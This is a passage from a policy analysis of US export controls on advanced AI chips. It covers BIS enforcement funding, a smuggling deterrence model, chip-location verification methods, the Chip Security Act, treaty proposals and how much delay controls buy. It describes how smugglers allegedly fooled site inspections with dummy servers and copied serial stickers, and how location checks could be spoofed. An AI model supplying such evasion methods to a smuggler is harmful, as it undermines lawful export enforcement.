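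The Bureau therefore brought in more than it spent, but much of the money came from a few large companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, the $278 million included $108 million in civil penalties, of which Cadence Design Systems owed $95 million for exporting chip-design software and hardware. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, the Bureau imposed $258 million in civil penalties, including a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines. That may be true on average, but an extra agent won't necessarily find another case as large as Applied Materials, and fines are much harder to collect from a smuggler's shell company.

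The administration has asked for much more money for fiscal 2027. The figures below come from the February hearing, Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* and *More Guards, No Guides*, and press reports on the number of agents.

| | Before the increase | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | $191m in the February testimony; about $235m implied by the request | $450m |
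| Enforcement funding | $122m | $301m |
| Special agents | Fewer than 200 | 290 more |
| Officers abroad | 11 in the February hearing; 25 in the request | Over 65 |

The Senate's spending bill would provide slightly less, $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither source explains why the two figures for officers abroad differ, but the higher one may include vacant posts.

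Whether the Bureau has 11 or 25 officers abroad, that is few for the work. The Bureau completed 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and its officers abroad did about 88% of them. That is 147 checks per officer, or almost three a week, if there are 11 officers, and 65 per officer if there are 25. These checks cover everything the Bureau controls, not just chips.

The Bureau has also lost experienced people. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites estimates former officials gave CBS that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, left within 18 months. It also cites The Atlantic's report that the Commerce Department used three or four agents at a time as bodyguards for Lutnick, which the department attributed to threats against him. The departures probably matter more, since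 four agents are about 2% of the total. The department's inspector general began reviewing its oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

Lawful exporters bear costs that don't appear in any of these budgets. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) warns that the Bureau is concentrating on enforcement while giving companies less guidance, which makes compliance more burdensome. The 2027 request includes nothing to reduce the backlog of licence applications.

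### When does smuggling stop paying?

Suppose a seller gains m if a sale goes undetected and loses S if the authorities catch it. With a probability p of getting caught, the expected profit is

(1 − p)m − pS

The trade is profitable as long as p is below m/(m + S). This is the earlier price formula rearranged, leaving out the cost of concealment. For a server that costs $550,000 and sells for $1 million, as in April 2026, m is $450,000. At the $3 million that sellers were asking in November, m is $2.45 million. The table gives the chance of detection at which a seller breaks even.

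| What the seller loses if caught | Sale price $1m | Sale price $3m |
|---|---|---|
| The server, but no fine | 45% | 82% |
| Twice the server's cost | 29% | 69% |
| Four times the server's cost | 17% | 53% |
| Four times the sale price | 10% | 17% |

US law currently limits the civil penalty on a large deal to about twice its value. At the February hearing Peters suggested that penalties could start at "four times the value of the unlawful transaction". How well such a fine deters smuggling depends heavily on whether "value" means the server's ordinary price or the smuggler's price. A fine based on the ordinary price deters less as the mark-up grows. If the fine is four times the smuggler's price, the break-even chance of being caught cannot exceed 20%, however high that price goes. Peters also cautioned that harsher penalties might discourage companies from reporting their own violations.

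Epoch AI's central estimate was that investigators and journalists had discovered about a quarter of chip smuggling. If every discovery led to punishment, a fine of four times the server's cost would have been enough to deter smuggling in April, but not in November. But many discoveries haven't led to punishment, and prosecutors still hadn't charged Megaspeed by late November 2026.

The formula leaves out prison, which can last up to 20 years for an export offence. A prison term falls on a person, so it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of servers. If a seller would pay $5 million to avoid prison and also faces a fine of four times the server's cost, the prospect of prison lowers the break-even chance from 17% to 6% for a single $1 million sale, but leaves it at about 17% for 100 sales that all come to light together. Prison therefore deters small sellers, or an employee with a good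 career to lose, more than it deters a large broker.

A company with no assets can ignore the fine. If the buyer has already paid and the company has moved the money, it may not lose what it spent on the server. A foreign seller is in a similar position. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the Bureau can impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller by itself, but an arrest requires an indictment and then extradition. Other governments have their own laws to enforce. Singapore helped American officials inspect Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and question one of its executives, but didn't find enough to charge her. Its prime minister told reporters, "We do not enforce America's export controls," according to The Korea Times.

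Punishment also comes late. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases that investigators reconstructed from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. In one, prosecutors filed charges in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. A seller who operates undisturbed for nearly three years collects m many times before incurring S once.

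It is hard to tell so far whether tougher enforcement has deterred anyone. Export penalties of all kinds rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled over the same period. But most of the smuggling probably took place before sellers could react to the penalties, and the biggest fines were for other offences. Chinese prices rose after the Supermicro charges, which is more encouraging for the authorities, though the crackdown was only one cause of the rise.

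### How could anyone check where the chips are?

Raising fines does little if the chance of detection stays low. Avellar and Grunewald examine checks that could be in use within about a year. The table also includes a more ambitious check, tracking every chip from the factory.

| Check | What it can detect | Main cost | Whom or what it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export papers | Direct sales to barred customers, mismatched quantities | Low, since software can read most documents | The companies that supply the papers |
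| Site visits | Chips missing from a data centre | High: trained staff have to travel | The inspector, and the list of chips that should be there |
| Live video | The same, less reliably | Cameras and an inspector's time | The video feed and the staff on site |
| Random return requests | Chips that have left the country | Shipping, secure storage and staff at embassies | The register of who owns each chip |
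| Location signals | Running chips that are too far away | Under $1m for software, then $2.5m to $12.5m a year | The chip's secret key and the reference servers |
| Tracking from the factory | Chips that disappear between owners | Record-keeping at every firm on the way | Every firm on the way |

Paperwork checks mainly catch careless sellers, because a determined smuggler can forge an invoice or hide behind a subsidiary. Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks' effectiveness as low.

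They rate site visits as highly effective, but the Supermicro indictment describes a way to defeat one. The defendants allegedly put dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of the machines they had sent to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. An inspector can guard against this by switching on a sample of machines and reading the chips' built-in digital identities. The inspector also needs to know which chips should be there, but the Bureau's export records show how many chips a company received over time, not how many it still has. Video is cheaper, but the operator might substitute AI-generated footage, so the inspector should make unexpected requests, such as asking for a particular rack to be opened.

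With return requests, the Bureau would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. This method is good at exposing large diversions. If a tenth of an owner's chips are missing, 20 requests have an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance is 18%. The requests shouldn't disrupt honest data centres much, because they already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips).

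A location check relies on the speed of light. A reference server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Each millisecond of round trip corresponds to about 100 kilometres of optical fibre. Singapore is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Hong Kong, so a server in Singapore waits at least 26 milliseconds longer for a reply from Hong Kong than for one from next door. But busy computers and networks also delay replies. If the check allows for 26 milliseconds of such delay, a chip in Hong Kong could pass as one in Singapore. An attacker might also take over a reference server. And a chip sends no signal while it is in a crate, so the check can reveal a diversion only when an expected chip fails to appear.

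Even so, this is probably the best value of the proposals. At $12.5 million a year, checking a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip, compared with Nvidia's planned price of $27,000 for one H200. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, also found it the cheapest option.

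Critics object that location checks are easy to fool and untested at scale, and that adding them could make chips less secure. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption plan that gave the government a way in and was used in only one commercial phone. The security worry is reasonable, but the comparison is loose, since a location check doesn't have to reveal anything the chip is working on. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that fooling the checks would be hard for a large data centre, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

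Tracking from the factory would cover chips while they are in transit. The first step is simple to track because Nvidia deals with a small number of server makers and big distributors. After that, the chips pass to many small resellers around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald don't think it is feasible to follow the paperwork for every chip. They suggest combining several checks, with location signals running all the time and a visit when something looks wrong.

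### What Nvidia has promised and Congress has drafted

Nvidia long avoided committing to chip tracking. In March 2026 its industry association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed his account.

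On 30 November, three days before its chief executive faced a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to install its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software will verify the identity and location of chips for government audits. Nvidia will also check sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer.

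The software tracks chips using data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Rajaraman and colleagues point out that data centre operators control software of this kind and can switch it off. Doing so would be a warning sign, but only useful if someone followed it up. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed what happens to a customer who refuses. The software covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

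A law could make tracking compulsory. On 3 December congressional leaders finished clearing three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None was law yet, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or of keeping an inventory of them.
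- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, after a period of negotiation with allies.

The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method open. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) lists site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, location signals and other methods that the department may choose. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, read the version that a House committee passed in March and noted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it gives the department up to a year and calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones. The objection about audits is sound, because an operator with notice can borrow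 chips or build dummies.

The bill would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses in *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, that the text doesn't require a kill switch. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licence before they could run.

### Are chips easier to police than drugs?

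Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, whereas coca and opium poppies grow on many small farms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Large groups of chips are also conspicuous. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of the size needed to house them.

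Under a national ban, the authorities can't make full use of the fact that data centres are visible from space. Chinese law doesn't forbid owning smuggled chips, so a data centre in China doesn't need to hide them, and American agents couldn't seize them even if they knew where they were. A data centre in Malaysia is just as visible, but satellite images don't show who its customers are.

Sales incentives weaken the advantage further. Nvidia earns the same on a chip whether or not somebody later smuggles it, so turning away a suspicious customer costs it money. Nvidia also isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. Distributors have similar incentives. Enforcement would be easier if a maker faced a penalty each time its chips went missing, such as a longer wait for its next licence.

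Older chips are another gap. Investigators in the Earthmade case found gaming cards and A100s, which date from 2020, as well as H100s. Engineers have tested location signals on the H100, but Nvidia's version will reportedly start with the Blackwell family. Someone who holds a smuggled chip can also refuse a software update. No public source identifies the owners of perhaps a million or more chips already in use.

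Small groups of chips are the hardest to find. One hundred H100-equivalents, or about five or six B300 servers, fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. This much computing power is too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but enough to run one whose weights have been published.

### An international ban on large training runs

Some researchers want a treaty banning the training of any model above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips, records of every transfer from factory to user, and hardware that stops when it reaches a limit.

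A smuggler today buys chips lawfully in one country and sells them in another. Under the treaty, chips would stay lawful for other uses, but no member country would allow a large unmonitored cluster. The smuggler would have to get chips out of registered sites, which should cost more than buying them normally, or find old, undeclared ones. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove where an unregistered cluster was going, because having it would be an offence. A developer also couldn't rent chips in another country, as Chinese companies do in Malaysia, unless that country had stayed out of the treaty.

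The reward for cheating would also grow, since whoever trained a forbidden model would have no lawful competitor. If the cheater were a government, there might be nobody who could impose the penalty S, and m/(m + S) would then be of little use. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover what should happen after inspectors detect a violation, or how rival governments would verify each other's policing.

They think inspectors could prevent misuse of registered chips, because inspectors could cut a site's power as a last resort. They also think tracking new chips is feasible while so few factories make them. Hidden chips are the difficulty, and a bigger one as the ban extends to smaller training runs. The table assumes a month-long training run on H100s at 40% of their peak speed.

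| Operations in the training run | H100s needed | Power | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | Very hard to hide |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW | Hard to hide |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually visible, unless deliberately hidden |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²³ | 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a container |

Published proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and the highest limits are much easier to enforce than the lowest. A developer could also evade a ban by using a tenth of the chips that a one-month run needs and training for ten months, which would let the run fit in a smaller data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors can visit every site above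 10 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt boundary rests on thin evidence, largely a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies with informants and better pictures may be good at finding smaller sites.

Better training methods will make enforcement harder, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts keep lowering the limit on computing power to match. Each reduction would bring more sites under inspection and make the forbidden ones easier to hide.

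Inspecting only the sites that governments declare would not be enough. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Ansari adds that the devices a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips to count operations, are the least developed.

Location signals and a chip register could be in use much sooner, and a government that built them to catch smugglers could later use them for a treaty. Starting early would help because inspectors might have to look for every chip sold without a record.

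## Do restrictions buy time?

Many defenders of AI restrictions no longer expect to keep the technology from rivals permanently and aim to delay them instead. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can slow China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He argues that a large lead over China would give democracies the "breathing room" to do this (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). A six-month delay would justify much smaller sacrifices than a five-year delay.

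### How falling costs weaken a ban

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, explains why a ban can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. An organisation will try to acquire an AI capability if the capability is worth more to it than it costs. Once a developer has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More organisations then find it worth acquiring. Since the authorities will let only some of them have it, the number they must keep out grows, and enforcement may eventually cost more than they can sustain.

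In an example with invented numbers, a capability costs $900 million and ten barred organisations would pay that much. Each year the cost falls by two-thirds and the number of willing buyers triples. After three years the capability costs about $33 million and 270 organisations would buy it. If watching each one costs $1 million a year, the annual bill rises from $10 million to $270 million, which is more than the Bureau of Industry and Security's entire funding in early 2026. A ban that doubled the cost would halve the number of buyers in this example, but the number would still triple every year.

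Sytsma's stylised model describes how these forces interact but doesn't estimate when any real ban will fail. Failure isn't inevitable in the model, because several conditions have to hold at once and governments can influence some of them. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of organisations rises. Location signals probably fit that description better than site visits, because one set of reference servers can check many chips.

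Making access harder can also push users toward channels that society can't monitor. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between monitored and unmonitored channels, and when a change in their relative costs backfires. For example, a programmer who loses a Claude account might download an open-weight model instead. Anthropic could have noticed if the programmer had started planning a cyberattack, but nobody monitors a model that runs on a private server.

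### How long is the delay?

A simple calculation gives a rough idea. If a ban multiplies the cost of a capability by k, and that cost falls by a factor of r each year, the buyer has to wait until falling costs have cancelled the increase. That takes

ln k / ln r years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The results below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| The ban multiplies the cost by | Cost falls threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
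|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

The delay is the same for rich and poor buyers, although rich buyers get the capability earlier with or without the restriction. Each doubling of the cost adds the same number of months, so a government that wants twice the delay has to square the cost multiplier.

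The available evidence on r is old. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. By 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for 90% less, which implies that the cost fell about 3.2-fold a year. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade, which is at least 2.5-fold a year. Both figures concern models that are tiny by today's standards, and Mosaic was describing its own product. The rate for current frontier models could be much higher, especially if AI speeds up AI research.

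k is just as uncertain, and it differs from the mark-up on chips because chips are only part of a project's cost. In December 2026 a B300 server cost between 2.5 and 3.9 times as much in China as in the United States. If chips make up 60% of a project's cost and their price quadruples, the whole project costs 2.8 times as much, which gives a delay of 11 months at r = 3. The increase is smaller for a developer that can rent chips or use older ones. A developer that needs 50,000 of the newest chips may be unable to get them at any price, in which case the formula understates the delay.

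A ban can also change r, because part of the fall in cost comes from better hardware, which a restricted buyer may not get. If a capability initially costs ten times what the buyer can pay and costs fall threefold a year, the buyer can afford it after 2.1 years. A ban that only doubles the cost adds 7.6 months to that wait. If the ban also slows the annual fall to 2.5-fold, the delay grows to 14 months, for a total wait of 3.3 years.

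But a ban might make its target innovate faster. To cancel the doubled cost in this example, the target's costs would have to fall 4.2-fold a year instead of threefold. For a capability that starts a thousand times too expensive, and so is more than six years away, a 3.35-fold annual fall would be enough. The ban raises costs once, while faster innovation compounds, so any speedup it causes matters more over longer periods.

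### What has happened to Chinese AI?

Chinese models perform about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. It also estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's computing power, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times. The estimates differ this much partly because it's hard to know how many smuggled and rented chips Chinese companies use, and to decide whether to count them as China's.

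Even the lower ratio should produce a longer lag than the one observed. At r = 3, a developer with a ninth of the compute would be two years behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of the difference to "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and train on similar specialised data that has since become cheaper. Ideas also leak through blog posts, parties and spies. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

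That is still less than two years. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing developers, so the ratio for a single training run is probably smaller than the national one. The true value of r may also be higher than three. A short lag is poor evidence that chips don't matter, because drafting can hide the effect of a shortage.

Moonshot's pause on new users, the Tencent president's complaint about the November rule and the high mark-ups on servers all suggest that the chip shortage is real. But they don't show how much better Chinese models would be with more chips. Chinese developers are also short of money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have bought less compute than those two even in an open market.

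Critics of the controls point to the progress Chinese developers have made despite them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of OpenRouter traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* describes a Chinese model from June 2026 that may match Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips.

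These facts can also be read in more than one way. Developers on OpenRouter may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap, not because it is the best. A gap in test scores necessarily shrinks as both sides approach full marks. And training a model on domestic chips shows that it can be done, but not that it was as quick or as cheap as it would have been on Nvidia's.

Neither side can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without controls. Comparing progress over time doesn't settle the question, because AI investment grew greatly in both countries while the rules kept changing. The controls were also incomplete. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that until November 2026 Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they couldn't lawfully buy. Defenders can therefore say that nobody has yet tried strict controls, and critics can answer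 that real controls always have gaps.

The "China Rule", an American export control from 2007, is an older case that allows a better comparison. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes research on it by Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen. They found that the rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but also that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Stout concludes that export controls buy time at best. The study is good evidence that firms respond to export controls by innovating, but weaker evidence that they end up more advanced than they would have been with the imports, since spending and patents measure effort better than results.

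### Does denial speed up rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American controls may have sped up the loss of the American lead. Some of their premises are much stronger than others.

Skeptics point out that three years of tightening rules on chips and chipmaking equipment didn't open a lasting gap, and that Chinese models are now at or near the frontier. The best reply is that the gap might have closed sooner without the rules, because Chinese developers could have followed the leaders just as easily and would have had more chips to do it with.

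The next premise is that scarcity forced Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. A shortage of chips does give a company a reason to economise, and DeepSeek became famous for doing so. But a company with plenty of chips also gains from efficient methods, because it can use the compute it saves to train a larger model. DeepSeek would presumably have done better with the same methods and ten times the compute. The premise is more convincing about giving models away, which suits a developer short of chips.

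Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the controls pushed China to make its own chips. But in their own example, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H200, even though it was better than domestic chips. The government would probably have promoted domestic chips anyway, so selling China more American chips might not have kept it dependent on them. Still, the controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to go along with the policy, because their American supply might be cut off.

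Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* suggests how much depends on Chinese chip factories. It models two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States shuts down smuggling and unapproved rental and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap is the compute installed in the United States divided by the total compute available to Chinese firms. The last column is this report's own calculation, which applies the delay formula to the ratio between the two gaps and assumes that the United States has the same amount of compute under both policies.

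| | Gap with looser controls | Gap with strict controls | Extra delay at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | 6 months |
| 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 13 months |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | 6 months |

Each row is based on the assumption that American policy has no effect on Chinese chip output. If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right, strict controls cause that output to grow quickly. The comparison for 2030 is then between looser controls with slow growth and strict controls with quick growth. The gap is fivefold in both cases, so strict controls would have given the United States an extra lead for several years but no extra lead by 2030. But Chinese chipmakers are already short of manufacturing capacity and memory, so they can't expand as fast as demand alone would allow.

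Another premise is that bans push other countries toward Chinese AI. When the US government cut off access to Fable 5 overnight, it showed foreign customers that depending on American AI is risky, and the easiest alternatives to find are Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The American Conservative adds that having more users gives a developer more data and feedback, which would help it improve its models. That is true of hosted models, but when customers run open weights on their own machines, the developer earns little and may never see how the model is used. The premise is therefore better evidence that bans reduce American influence and sales than that they speed up Chinese research. It also applies much more to sudden bans on everyone than to a stable rule on selling chips to China.

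Restrictions by nationality can hurt the country that imposes them. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from the think tank MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born. This is a strong objection to the June order as first written, but the later exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees answers most of it. The objection does not apply to restrictions on chip exports.

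Finally, they point out that China leads in areas that American export controls can't reach. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and it is ahead in batteries, power generation and industrial robots. But a control can work without reaching every input if it blocks an essential one. Stout makes a better version of this argument, which is that weaker chips can do the same work if there is enough power to run more of them. That still depends on whether China's factories can make enough of those chips. Rare earths matter for a different reason, because China could withhold them in retaliation.

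### What is the time for?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. Nobody can judge whether a seven-month delay is a success without some idea of what the extra time is meant to achieve.

For some, the answer depends on how soon AI can build its own successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes a debate in which Anthropic and its allies think this may be months away and tighter controls are urgent, while Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang regards it as another step in the normal course of development. Gaining a few months could justify almost any sacrifice if the leader gets a decisive advantage at that point, but much less if the effects arrive gradually.

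A country can also use up its lead by slowing down. Amodei warns that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese developers will overtake them. ChinaTalk thinks American companies would lose less of their lead than this suggests, because Chinese developers depend on American models. If learning from those models is worth about six months of progress, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would go about six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. This only works if the delayed models stay secret and Chinese developers can't make up the loss with their own research.

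Other uses of the delay need very different amounts of time. A seven-month delay is useful for repairing software flaws but too short to fit chips with licence locks, which would take at least five and a half years on the estimate Ansari cites. Every delay in the first column of the earlier table is much shorter than that, even with a tenfold increase in cost.

It also matters who is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the decision to publish weights, defines a "capability moat" as the difference between what a privileged actor and a poorly funded one can do. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and a foreign government has a 90% chance of finding an equally useful substitute within a year, while a small criminal group has a 20% chance. If the model is worth q to each of them, the expected moat is 0.7q. Publishing would add 0.8q to what the group can expect to have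 but only 0.1q to what the government can, so withholding mainly holds back the group. A wide moat doesn't mean that total risk is low, however, because the government may do more damage than the group.

Small groups are hard to restrict because developing a model of a given ability keeps getting easier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* warns that a limit set at a fixed level of ability would gradually apply to more and smaller organisations, and perhaps one day to individual citizens. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that terrorists will try to use AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks a serious attempt to keep powerful models from everyone would fail and would damage freedom.

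Sytsma therefore advises governments to use the delay to control the other things an attacker needs. A model that explains how to make a dangerous virus doesn't supply the laboratory, the trained staff or the DNA. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and screening works just as well after the model's weights have been published. Khawam (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026) likewise thinks export controls can still help after publication if they apply at the right points.

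Cyberattacks have fewer such points, because an attacker with a capable model needs little more than rented computers and a target with a flaw. Targets therefore have to provide most of the protection themselves. Stout argues that free models running on local machines may be the only affordable way to detect fraudulent emails and check activity logs on billions of devices. A restriction that keeps those models from defenders as well as attackers delays both, so the defenders lose the time it was meant to give them.
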